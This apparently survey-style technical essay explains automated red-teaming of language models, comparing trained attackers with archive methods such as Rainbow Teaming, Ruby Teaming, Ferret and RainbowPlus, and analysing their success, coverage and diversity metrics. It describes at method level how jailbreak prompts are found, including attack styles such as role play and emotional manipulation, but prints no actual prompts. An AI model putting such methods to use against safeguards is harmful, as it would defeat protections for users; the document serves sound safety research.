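# Red-teaming language models with archives and strategy libraries instead of attacker training

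## How an attacker can improve while its weights stay fixed

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately searching for inputs that make it behave unsafely, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses before users encounter them. People first did this by hand, which is slow. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the red team for Meta's chatbot Llama 2-Chat had over 350 people, who gathered 14 batches of prompts in several months.

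In automated red-teaming, one language model (the attacker) writes prompts to test another (the target), and a judge, usually a third model, scores how unsafe each response is. Developers can improve a weak attacker by training it, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine what it writes. Or they can leave the weights fixed and add to a store outside the model, either an archive of prompts that worked or a library of described strategies that the attacker looks up when it needs one. It is still unsettled how a growing store compares with training in the range of failures it uncovers and in its success after the target has changed.

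### The loop, and why developers repeat it

The basic loop comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the judge was a smaller model trained to recognise offensive replies. The attacker wrote half a million questions without seeing any examples, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The loop needs only the target's text, so it also works on models whose internals are closed. However, if the judge classifies a certain kind of harmful reply as safe, the loop misses that whole kind of failure.

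One pass of red-teaming yields a list of failures that goes out of date, because the target's weak points change once developers train it to respond safely to those prompts. MART therefore alternates between attack and repair. In each round the attacker writes prompts resembling its earlier successes, the target responds, and two reward models score the responses, one for safety and one for helpfulness. MART then trains the attacker on the prompts that drew unsafe responses and the target on the responses that scored well on both measures. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe responses on 752 held-out adversarial prompts had dropped from 31.4% to 4.8%.

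Those percentages come from the same safety model that selected the training data, so the human evaluation is safer to rely on. On the same test set, human annotators saw a drop from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of about half, compared with 85% by the automatic score. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds the judge to the alternation, training it on new attacks and responses over successive rounds.

Repair is also why developers want many kinds of attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training needs diverse examples if the target is to resist a wide range of attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore asks for an attacker that keeps producing varied successful attacks.

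### Where the experience goes

Unless something carries over from one attempt to the next, the attacker starts from nothing every time. Trained attackers carry it in their weights. Fine-tuning does this by raising the probability of prompts that have already worked; MART trains on pairs, an earlier successful prompt as input and a later one as output. Reinforcement learning lets the attacker write freely and uses the judge's score as the reward. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, give the usual objective:

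$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the target's response, $r$ the judge's score and $\pi_\theta$ the attacker with weights $\theta$. The second term penalizes the attacker, with strength $\lambda$, for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This limits mode collapse, in which the attacker's output narrows to a few kinds of prompt. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, the most aggressive attacker trained this way drew offensive replies over 40% of the time. Once trained, the attacker can write new prompts without a new search.

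An archive keeps the prompts themselves. Perez and colleagues tried a simple version called stochastic few-shot generation, in which the attacker sees five old questions as examples before it writes each new one. An old question's chance of being selected is proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the judge's probability that it drew an offensive reply and $T$ is 0.1, so a question with $r = 0.9$ has roughly 3,000 times the chance of one with $r = 0.1$. In one step of improvement against one fixed target, this method drew about the same share of offensive replies as supervised fine-tuning on successful questions from the same pool, and its questions were more varied. The pool never grew after the first pass. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) instead adds every newly scored prompt to the pool and uses both good and bad examples as demonstrations for the next round.

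MART reports a less encouraging result. An attacker with fixed weights, given several adversarial prompts in its instructions, had the lowest success of all the methods tested while the target went through rounds of safety training. The two findings are compatible because only MART's target was changing. Neither paper tests a prompting attacker that draws on an organised store with rules for selecting and replacing entries.

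A strategy library stores descriptions of attack methods, with records of how each performed. A description such as "frame the request as fiction" can be used for a topic nobody has tried yet, whereas a stored prompt is tied to its own topic and wording. But the attacker has to write a new attack from the description each time, and may do it badly. *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025), which presents a multi-turn red-teaming agent, treats choosing a tactic and executing it as separate things to learn, because a good tactic fails when it is executed badly.

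With either kind of store, the attacker model receives better material over time, but its underlying capability stays the same. Developers can read that material, delete parts of it or give it to a different attacker model, none of which is easy with knowledge stored in weights. But a larger store will not help if the attacker model cannot write a certain kind of prompt even when given good examples.

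### MAP-Elites

The organised archives in red-teaming come from quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computation. Quality-diversity search returns a collection of the best solutions it can find of each kind, rather than the single best solution that ordinary optimisation looks for. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015) developed it on neural networks and soft robots in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

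The user supplies a function $f(x)$ that measures the quality of a solution $x$ and a function $b(x)$ that returns its features. Dividing each feature into ranges or categories produces a grid of cells. For robots, $f$ could be speed and the features could be height and weight, so the algorithm would look for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight. For prompts, $f$ can be the judge's score, and the features can be the two that Rainbow Teaming uses, risk category and attack style. A solution's list of feature values is its descriptor, and the solution that currently holds a cell is that cell's elite.

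1. Seed: generate a batch of random solutions and place each in the cell that matches its descriptor, keeping the better one where two collide.
2. Select: pick a filled cell at random, with equal chances for all, and copy its elite.
3. Mutate: change the copy, or combine it with another elite.
4. Evaluate: run the new solution, and record its quality and its features.
5. Assign: find the cell to which those features belong.
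6. Keep the better solution: if the cell is empty, the newcomer takes it; if not, the newcomer replaces the elite only when it scores higher.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the algorithm in essentially this form more than a decade later.

Prompts compete only within their own cell, so one that scores 0.3 in a difficult cell survives even if the archive holds many prompts at 0.9 elsewhere. Its offspring may score higher, and they may land in other cells. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in a task where small neural networks read an eight-pixel image. Most elites had a parent nearby on the grid, but longer lineages passed through many regions. They take this as evidence that solutions to one problem can be stepping stones to solving another. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites also found a better single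 best network than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone. Mouret and Clune call the paper a preliminary draft and warn that its data may change, and a result on networks of this kind is at most a reason to try the method on prompts.

A cell may stay empty because no solution with those features exists or because the search failed to produce one. A developer therefore can't tell from an empty cell for fraud and role play whether the target is robust or the search was unlucky. The search can also stall in filled cells. Step 6 discards anything worse than the current elite, so the search can get stuck where every path to a better solution leads through a worse one. *Quality Diversity* (2016) points out this risk in its comparison of such algorithms on robot mazes.

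### What the scores measure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts whose responses an evaluator calls unsafe. For $n$ prompts,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(x_i, y_i)$$

where $u$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 otherwise. It matters which prompts enter the count. Samvelyan and colleagues compute ASR over the prompts in the finished archive, which are the survivors of a long selection, while a trained attacker's ASR often describes everything it writes. The same percentage can then stand for very different numbers of failed attempts.

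The other two measures need a grid. Let $B$ be the set of cells and $q_b$ the best score in cell $b$, with $q_b = 0$ if the cell is empty. Then

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{\text{number of filled cells}}{|B|}, \qquad \mathrm{QD\text{-}score} = \sum_{b \in B} q_b$$

Wang and colleagues use both in this form for grids of risk category and attack style. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, which gives a higher figure when some combinations cannot occur.

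Suppose a grid has two risk categories and two attack styles, and the evaluator counts any score of 0.5 or more as unsafe. One attacker's archive fills three of the four cells with prompts that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so its coverage is 75% and its QD-score is 1.8. Another attacker writes 100 successful prompts, but they all land in one cell, and the best scores 0.95.

| | ASR | Coverage | QD-score | Best score |
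|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 | 67% | 75% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 successes in one cell | 100% | 25% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The attacker with 100 successes wins if judged by ASR or by the single best prompt, but it has left three quarters of the grid empty. The comparison is fair even though that attacker never used a grid, because one can sort its prompts into cells afterwards. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) does this for search methods that keep no archive, and randomises the layout of the common grid to avoid favouring methods built on a grid.

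Coverage and QD-score can each mislead when used alone. In the mazes of *Quality Diversity*, three MAP-Elites runs filled all 1,024 cells but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 (41%) out of a possible 1,024,000, because many cells held robots stuck in a dead end. A QD-score can hide gaps, since two prompts at 0.9 in a 2×2 grid add up to 1.8, the same as the three prompts in the example, but leave half the cells empty. Both measures also depend on how the grid is divided. If the two attack styles in the example are merged, so that 0.9 and 0.6 share a cell and 0.3 has the other, coverage rises to 100% and the QD-score drops to 1.2, although the prompts haven't changed.

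Self-BLEU needs no grid. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a text shares with reference texts, and Self-BLEU applies it within a set $X$ of prompts:

$$\mathrm{Self\text{-}BLEU}(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{BLEU}(x,\, X \setminus \{x\})$$

Lower Self-BLEU values mean more varied wording. Papers compute the score differently, so their values are seldom comparable. Perez and colleagues, for example, compare each question with 1,000 sampled ones and take the highest overlap. Wang and colleagues rightly object that varied wording need not mean varied attacks, since a hundred differently phrased role-play prompts about one crime can have a low Self-BLEU and still occupy one cell.

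### Freshness

All of these scores describe an attacker against a target at one moment. Freshness is how far an attacker still finds successful attacks, different from its earlier ones, after the target has changed. One way to put a number on it is to let the attacker write $n$ prompts against the changed target and count those that both succeed and differ enough from the set $S$ of its earlier successes:

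$$\mathrm{Freshness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(x_i, y_i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{s \in S} \mathrm{sim}(x_i, s) < \tau\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the choice of similarity measure and threshold $\tau$. For example, a strict threshold on similarity of wording will give a different result from one on similarity of attack style.

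MART provides a partial measure of freshness. In its second round, the target gave unsafe responses to 10.1% of the fixed test prompts but to 31.9% of the prompts that the retrained attacker had just written. A developer who tested only on the fixed prompts would have underestimated the current attacker's success rate by about a factor of three. By the fourth round, the rate on new prompts had fallen to 10.2%, and Ge and colleagues stopped there because so few successes remained to train on. These rates cover only the success half of freshness. MART's attacker is instructed to write prompts similar to earlier ones, and the rates do not show how far the new prompts had moved. Attacks that append an optimised string of characters to a request drew the most harmful responses in the first round but declined the most over time, losing much of their effect once the target had gone through safety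 training.

An archive's recorded scores can become outdated when the target model changes. Suppose every cell of the 2×2 grid holds a prompt that scored 0.9, and safety training then teaches the target to refuse all four. Coverage stays at 100% and the recorded QD-score stays at 3.6 until somebody runs the prompts again. The old scores can also obstruct the search. If a new prompt scores 0.5 against the changed target, it is the only working attack in its cell, but step 6 of MAP-Elites discards it because the recorded 0.9 is higher. Rescoring the whole archive before the search resumes fixes this, and takes one query to the target and one to the judge for each stored prompt. Strategy libraries have the same weakness, because their performance records may rank a method highly for successes against an earlier version of the target.

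## Rainbow Teaming: an archive of risk categories and attack styles

Rainbow Teaming applies MAP-Elites to prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues use one language model to rewrite stored prompts and another to decide which of two prompts to keep in a cell of the archive. The first model is the attacker, which they call the mutator. It is an instruction-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and its weights stay fixed.

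The archive is a 10×10 grid in which each cell holds at most one prompt. The rows are risk categories, including criminal planning, fraud and scams, self-harm, and cybercrime. The columns are attack styles, or ways of presenting a request, such as role play, misspellings, emotional manipulation, and historical scenarios. Some risk categories and attack styles overlap. For example, terrorism has a separate row from violence and hate, and slang has a separate column from uncommon dialects.

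### One pass through the loop

The main safety runs start without outside data. The attacker writes prompts for the risk categories and then rewrites them in the attack styles. After that, each iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a parent prompt from the archive, with equal chances for every stored prompt.
2. Choose a different cell for the new prompt, for example fraud and misspellings, favouring cells whose current prompts score badly.
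3. Rewrite the parent once per feature. The first rewrite moves it to the new risk category and the second puts the result into the new attack style.
4. Measure the word overlap between the result and its parent with BLEU, and discard the result unless it scores below 0.6.
5. Send the new prompt to the target and record the response.
6. If the cell is empty, store the prompt. Otherwise show the judge the new response beside the stored response to the elite, and keep the prompt whose response the judge finds more unsafe.

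The attacker uses examples for the rewriting in step 3. All risk categories share one template, while each attack style has its own handcrafted set of examples. The judge in step 6 is another instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B. It compares the two responses without seeing the prompts. It votes several times with the order swapped, because language models tend to favour a response for its position.

In step 6, a prompt enters an empty cell even if the target refused it, so all 100 cells can fill up without a single success, and we learn almost nothing about this grid from its coverage. The archive also keeps the target's old responses for the judge to compare against, and these become outdated if the target changes, just as stored scores do.

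MAP-Elites would compare two numerical scores at this point. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer a pairwise judge because language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one, and because no later prompt can beat one that has already scored the maximum of 1.0. To test this, they built a version that decided replacements using the probability of "unsafe" from Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. That version did better than the pairwise version when Llama Guard evaluated the archive and worse when GPT-4 did, which suggests that the search was exploiting quirks of Llama Guard. Its archive also hardly changed after scores reached the maximum, while the pairwise version kept replacing prompts.

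Samvelyan and colleagues take the continued replacements as a sign that the prompts were still improving. That may be so, but an inconsistent judge would also keep replacing prompts after progress had stopped. Pairwise judging also allows a cell's recorded score to fall, which cannot happen in MAP-Elites, because a new prompt can win the comparison with a lower Llama Guard score than the elite it replaces. In *Ferret*, Pala (2024) returned to numerical scoring with a reward model and reported a higher success rate than Rainbow Teaming's.

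### Why the cell comes first

MAP-Elites mutates a solution, then measures its features to find its cell, which works well when the features are easy to measure. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes the direct forerunner of Rainbow Teaming, a search for situations in simulated football that a strong game-playing agent handles badly. Its cells are areas of the pitch, and a simple function reads the ball's coordinates from each situation without error. Deciding whether a prompt counts as role play or as emotional manipulation, however, takes judgement, and a classifier would sometimes get it wrong.

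Choosing the cell in advance avoids the need for that classifier. It also guards against biases that could otherwise lead the attacker to neglect whole categories. And it lets the search direct more attempts to cells that don't have a good prompt yet.

Nothing in the loop checks whether the new prompt has the features of its cell. Its label in the archive records only what the attacker was told to write. The attacker may ignore part of the instruction, or the second rewrite may undo the first. The judge can't detect either error, because it isn't given the prompts, and its instructions ask for the more harmful response without mentioning a category. If a prompt in a fraud cell has drifted towards violence and draws a more harmful response than the elite, it replaces the elite.

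When Llama Guard evaluates the finished archive, it counts a success only if the response violates the risk category assigned to the prompt. About 95% of prompts succeed against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat, which is good evidence that the grid's row labels are roughly accurate. Neither evaluator checks attack style, so there is no similar evidence for the columns. Ten filled cells for fraud show that the attacker received ten different style instructions, but the prompts could contain fewer than ten distinct styles. A fair comparison of coverage with a trained attacker would therefore run both sets of prompts through the same classifier.

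### Which cells get the attempts

The choice in step 2 depends on a fitness score $F$, which is Llama Guard's probability that the response to the cell's current prompt is unsafe. The score has no say in who wins a cell. Samvelyan and colleagues want low-fitness cells to get more attempts, so a cell's weight has to fall as its fitness rises:

$$p(z) = \frac{e^{-F[z]/t}}{\sum_{z'} e^{-F[z']/t}}$$

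Here $z$ is a cell and $t$ is a temperature that controls how strong the preference is. The published pseudocode omits the minus sign and has $e^{F[z]/t}$, beside the comment "Bias towards low fitness archive cells". Without the minus sign, the formula favors high-fitness cells instead. Samvelyan's thesis also omits it. An implementation based on the pseudocode needs the minus sign added to match the comment.

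For example, at $t = 0.5$, three cells with fitness 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have weights $e^{-1.8} = 0.165$, $e^{-1} = 0.368$ and $e^{-0.2} = 0.819$, which add up to 1.352. Dividing each weight by that total gives the chances in the second column.

| Fitness of the cell | Corrected sign, t = 0.5 | Corrected sign, t = 0.1 | Printed sign, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.03% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 1.8% | 27% |
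| 0.1 | 61% | 98% | 12% |

The safety experiments used $t = 0.1$, which makes the preference for low-fitness cells extreme. Suppose 99 cells have a fitness of 0.9 and one has 0.1. With the corrected sign, the weak cell would receive about 97% of all attempts at $t = 0.1$, against about 5% at $t = 0.5$. That is efficient if the cell only needs more attempts. But if the target is robust there, or if Llama Guard misjudges responses in that category, most of those attempts are wasted and the other 99 cells barely improve.

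### Success rates against the models of the time

Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations against each target and had GPT-4 evaluate the finished archives, averaging over three runs. About 92% of the prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat were not meaningfully more resistant than the 7B version, with success rates of 90% or above. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. But *RedTWIZ* (2025) still uses the grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, though its cells hold sets of prompts for whole conversations.

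The rates also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The targets ran without one. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave Llama 2-chat 7B its original system prompt, which stresses safety, the rate fell from 92% to 51% according to GPT-4 and from 95% to 74% according to Llama Guard. Meta had already dropped that prompt because it led the model to refuse harmless questions. A developer who deploys a model with strict instructions should therefore expect a lower success rate than the headline figure, at least for a model like this one.

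Filling the archive also takes many attempts. Each iteration handles a batch of prompts, and the paper gives the batch size as 16 in its discussion of cost but as 32 in its list of settings. Over 2,000 iterations, that makes 32,000 or 64,000 candidates for 100 cells. The similarity filter removes about 24% of them, which leaves roughly 24,000 or 49,000 for the target to answer. The search probably discarded many successful prompts, because a more harmful prompt replaces the one already in its cell.

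### What the archive contributes

Two baselines test whether reusing prompts across cells helps. In the first, called No Stepping Stones, the attacker writes each prompt from scratch for the chosen risk category, without seeing a parent prompt, then rewrites it in the attack style. Samvelyan keeps everything else the same, including the selection of a winner in each cell, so any difference in results comes from showing the attacker old prompts. The full method ended with a higher success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B than this baseline did. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a fixed attacker can improve through its archive.

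The second baseline, Same Cell Mutations, shows the attacker a parent but puts the new prompt back into the parent's cell. It also performed worse than the full method. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that moving prompts between categories is valuable. This fits the stepping-stone idea behind MAP-Elites, because a prompt that works for criminal planning may need only small changes to work for hacking. However, if this baseline still draws parents with equal chances, it spreads its attempts evenly over the grid instead of favoring weak cells as the full method does, which could explain some of its deficit.

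A separate trivia experiment measured the value of reuse. It searched for questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answers wrongly and the 70B version answers better. The grid's three features were topic, question word and length. A successful question scored 1, and a failed one could still fill an empty cell with a score of 0.1.

| | Mean score | Coverage | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| With stored questions as parents | 0.91 | 97% | 0.50 |
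| Written from scratch each time | 0.79 | 90% | 0.60 |

If the mean covers only filled cells, these scores mean that about 90% and 77% of the questions worked. The version without parents left gaps mainly among the short questions. The archive improved success, coverage and variety, though the attacker that wrote from scratch was already fairly good. Trivia is an easier setting than safety because the target has not been trained to resist.

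The filter on similarity to the parent has the opposite effect on the success rate. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search with and without it:

| | ASR (GPT-4) | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 | 3.10 |
| Without the filter | 99% | 0.79 | 6.35 |

The compression ratio measures how much a standard program can shrink the archive's text, so more repetition means a higher ratio. Without the filter, the attacker copies an effective prompt almost unchanged into many cells with different labels. The copies all succeed, so the ASR rises to 99%. A developer who watched only the ASR would switch the filter off and end up with a worse collection.

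This result also shows that unchecked labels are a practical problem. Nearly identical prompts cannot represent very different attack styles, yet the loop accepted them in separate cells. The filter removes some of these near-duplicates but does not check the labels. It compares a prompt only with its parent, so prompts from different parents can still resemble each other. It also measures only wording, so a rephrased copy of the same attack gets through.

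### How far to trust the counts

Samvelyan and colleagues checked their two automatic evaluators, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, against human labels. Four of them labelled the responses to 100 prompts from archives for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-chat, without knowing the mix of data or the automatic scores. The annotators agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. The two evaluators agreed with each other 79% of the time.

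Some of this agreement is due to chance. The humans called 70% of the responses unsafe on average, and two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time. The observed 83% is about 60% of the way from there to perfect agreement. The same calculation gives about 56% for GPT-4 with the humans and 44% for Llama Guard, so GPT-4 is nearly as good a substitute for a human annotator as another human is, while Llama Guard is weaker. The overall rates differ less than the individual verdicts. On the same 100 responses, GPT-4 called 66% unsafe and Llama Guard 77%. Since GPT-4 called slightly fewer responses unsafe than the humans did, there is no sign that it inflated the 92%. However, all four annotators were authors using Llama Guard's definition of harm, so outsiders might judge the responses differently.

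The evaluators disagree when the task is more specific. In the main experiments, the attacker can choose any request within a risk category, but JailbreakBench supplies 100 specific harmful behaviours. Samvelyan and colleagues used these as rows and the ten attack styles as columns to produce 1,000 prompts. They compared the results with PAIR, a method in which a language model, also with fixed weights, repeatedly revises a prompt for one given request. For each prompt, they generated four responses and counted a success if any was harmful.

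| | PAIR, same attacker model | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Jailbreaks, JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviours, JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Jailbreaks, Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Behaviours, Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.74 | 0.51 |

On the same Rainbow Teaming prompts, one classifier detects 66 jailbreaks and the other detects 8, which are success rates of 6.6% and 0.8%. Both are far below 92%, even though each prompt had four chances to succeed. It is evidently much easier to get a model to produce something unsafe in a broad category than to get it to carry out one specific request. The headline rate measures success in broad categories, but specific requests may matter more to a developer worried about particular misuse.

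Rainbow Teaming outperforms PAIR under both classifiers, but the size of the lead is uncertain. PAIR's developers had reported successes on four behaviours with another attacker model, Mixtral, and the difference between seven and four is small. Counting behaviours is also fairer than counting jailbreaks, because PAIR works on one task at a time and isn't designed to collect several prompts for it. The prompt counts don't reflect equal effort either, since Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 prompts are what remained after a search in batches of 64, and the total excludes the rejected candidates.

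For cybersecurity, the grid combined ten tactics from MITRE's catalogue of cyberattacks with ten ranges of prompt length, and the search ran for 200 iterations. Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B Instruct classified outputs as malicious or not, following the CyberSecEval test procedure, both during the search and in the final evaluation. The final evaluation gave a success rate of 100% for all four targets. Human experts reviewed one run per target and found success rates of 94% for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for CodeLlama 7B Instruct, and 80% for both Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B Instruct.

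A search that optimises against a test should do well on it, so the 100% is not very informative. Samvelyan and colleagues call for better evaluation in this field. The experts' lowest figures are for the two models that also served as judges. Those models are also the two largest targets, so the experiment can't show whether the judges misjudge output like their own or whether larger models are harder to attack. The main safety experiments avoid the worst of this problem because they don't use GPT-4 in the search.

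These experiments show that the archive helps a fixed attacker and that Rainbow Teaming beats another fixed attacker. None of them includes an attacker trained by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so they cannot show whether Rainbow Teaming finds more kinds of failure than a trained attacker would.

### The limits and the authors' replies

People choose the features and categories before the search starts, and the search cannot add any. If nobody thought of an attack style, the grid has no column for it, and filling the grid does not reveal the omission. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave automatic discovery of features to future work. Until then, people must handcraft examples for each new attack style.

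The grid also limits the number of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues report hundreds of effective prompts from a single run, but a finished 10×10 archive can't hold more than 100. They suggest adding features or categories, storing several prompts per cell, or collecting prompts from earlier stages of the run, which they think could increase the total tenfold. However, adding a third feature with ten values would cut the standard run's average from about 320 to 640 attempts per cell to about 32 to 64, unless the run made more attempts overall.

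That budget is already large. Each iteration takes two calls to the attacker, one to the target and four to the judge, or 14,000 batched calls over a full run. A run usually took around two days on a cluster of A100 chips. Samvelyan and colleagues reply that the resulting prompts are a competitive alternative to prompts gathered from people, and that a judge reliable enough to decide in one call would reduce the compute needed. That would cut the calls per iteration from seven to four. They don't compare the cost of a run with that of human red-teaming, so whether the prompts are a competitive alternative remains a matter of opinion.

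Rainbow Teaming also concedes that an undirected search is unlikely to produce a prompt for one specific purpose, such as a fake news story about a named politician, and argues that this makes the method less attractive for misuse. The paper's JailbreakBench experiment weakens that argument because it shows that users can direct the search through the categories they choose for the archive. With specific behaviours in place of the broad categories, the method found more jailbreaks than PAIR, which was designed to target specific behaviours.

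Samvelyan and colleagues also withheld the prompts that tell the attacker how to rewrite, which makes sense for safety. But the method's performance depends so heavily on the handcrafted examples in those prompts that other groups can't fully reproduce it. Later papers that use Rainbow Teaming as a baseline may therefore report scores that reflect their own rewriting prompts as much as the original algorithm.

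## Later archive designs: memory, numerical scores and several prompts per cell

Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell and no record of the prompts it replaces. It also never checks whether a prompt belongs in its cell, and it cannot add categories beyond those defined in advance. Each later design changes the step that causes one of these weaknesses, though most use smaller attacker models than Rainbow Teaming did.

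### A memory of earlier winners

When Rainbow Teaming replaces a prompt, it keeps no information about why the new one did better. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives each cell a memory of its last three winning prompts. A separate critic model comments on how well each winner drew a harmful response in the cell's risk category. The attacker receives these prompts and comments when it rewrites a new prompt into the cell's attack style. The remaining steps follow Rainbow Teaming, so the extra computation comes from one critic call per winning prompt and from the attacker's longer instructions.

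The grid had 11 risk categories and ten attack styles. Mistral 7B was the attacker, judge and critic, and the target was Llama 2-chat 7B. Over 3,000 iterations, Ruby Teaming reached an ASR of 74%, while Rainbow Teaming, which Toh and colleagues reran, levelled off at 54%. Ruby Teaming's archive then held 81 successful prompts. GPT-4 wrote 271 variations on them, and 61% of those also succeeded, so a finished archive can seed a larger collection with little extra work.

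Toh and colleagues also report two measures of how evenly the successes spread over the risk categories. In their usual forms, with $p_i$ as category $i$'s share of the total success, these are

$$\mathrm{SEI} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln 11}, \qquad \mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Shannon's index (SEI) rose from 0.89 to 0.95 and Simpson's (SDI) from 0.87 to 0.90. Ruby Teaming had no success in one category. Equal success in the other ten would give 0.96 and 0.90, so its successes were spread almost as evenly as possible across those ten. But neither index accounts for attack styles or the overall success rate. An attacker that succeeded 10% of the time in every category would get the best possible score on both.

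A larger memory did not reliably help. After 1,000 iterations, the ASR was 62% with two stored prompts per cell, 65% with three and 49% with four. Toh and colleagues report one figure for each size, without the spread over repeated runs, so the difference between two and three may be due to chance. The drop at four is large enough to suggest that a 7-billion-parameter attacker uses long instructions poorly, but the experiment did not test this.

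### Mislabelled prompts and ranked rewrites

Pala and the three Ruby Teaming researchers then built Ferret, which changes how a prompt enters the archive. The attacker generates several rewrites for the chosen cell instead of one, and the target responds to each. Llama Guard 2 discards rewrites that don't match the cell's risk category. A scoring function ranks the rest, and the best one replaces the cell's current elite if it scores higher. The Ferret paper also gives the formula for choosing cells with the correct sign, as $e^{(1-F)/t}$.

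Pala and colleagues tried several scoring functions for Ferret, including a reward model. To train it, they ran Rainbow Teaming with five rewrites per iteration and ranked the rewrites and the existing elite by harmfulness. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 24,000 pairs of prompts that were adjacent in these rankings. The reward model that selects Ferret's prompts is thus trained on earlier attacks, although the attacker's own weights stay fixed.

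The results below are for Llama 2-chat 7B, at each method's best point within 2,000 iterations according to Llama Guard 2.

| | ASR (Llama Guard 2) | ASR (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, rerun | 49% | 92% |
| Rainbow Teaming with the category filter | 89% | 81% |
| Ferret, ranked by Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% |
| Ferret, ranked by a Mistral judge | 97% | 75% |
| Ferret, ranked by the reward model | 95% | 95% |

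The paper's main result is an improvement of 46 percentage points over Rainbow Teaming, from 49% to 95%. The category filter alone accounts for 40 of those points. Llama Guard 2 counts a success only if the response violates the cell's own risk category, whereas GPT-4 accepts any unsafe response. The baseline scores 49% under Llama Guard 2 and 92% under GPT-4, which suggests that many of its prompts worked but were filed under the wrong risk category. With the original 70-billion-parameter attacker, the category labels were mostly accurate without any check, but a 7-billion-parameter attacker evidently needs one.

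When evaluated with GPT-4, the reward model adds only three points over plain Rainbow Teaming, and against Llama 3-Instruct 8B it is one point behind (89% to 90%). It still looks like the best scoring function for Llama 2-chat, because its results are similar under both evaluators. Ranking by Llama Guard 2 reaches 100% when Llama Guard 2 is also the evaluator but 78% with GPT-4, the same overfitting that Samvelyan and colleagues found with the first Llama Guard.

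Ferret can take more work per iteration than the baseline. With five rewrites per iteration, 2,000 iterations would require up to 10,000 responses from the target, against 2,000 for a baseline that writes one. Running time is therefore a fairer comparison, and Pala and colleagues compared Ferret's with that of the baseline with the category filter. With Llama Guard 2 as the judge, Ferret reached 75% in 112 minutes instead of 202, and 90% in 299 minutes instead of 352. With GPT-4 as the judge, it reached 80% in 416 minutes instead of 440. Most of the time saved therefore comes early in the search. A developer who wants to use the reward model also has to train it first.

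*RedTWIZ* adapts Ferret's archive, with scores that depend mainly on whether the target writes malicious code. *FERRET: Framework for Expansion Reliant Red Teaming* (2026) is a different system, which attacks through conversations with text and images.

### Many prompts in one cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps the successful prompts that an archive with one prompt per cell would discard. A small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, estimates the probability that each response is unsafe, and any prompt whose response scores above 0.6 joins the cell without replacing another.

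Scoring each candidate separately lets a cell hold many prompts without much extra computation. If a cell holds 100 prompts and the attacker writes 20 new ones, comparing each new prompt with every stored one takes 2,000 judgements, while scoring the new prompts separately takes 20, which the computer can process together. The disadvantage is that a prompt scoring 0.61 stays in the archive even after the search has found one scoring 0.95. The update rule also does not check whether a new prompt resembles those already in the cell.

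Storing more prompts per cell raises the number of attacks without changing coverage. For example, in a grid with fraud and cybercrime as rows and role play and misspellings as columns, the search might find working prompts in three cells, with best scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and nothing for fraud with misspellings.

| | Stored attacks | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 3 | 75% | 2.4 |
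| Ten prompts per cell | 30 | 75% | 2.4 |

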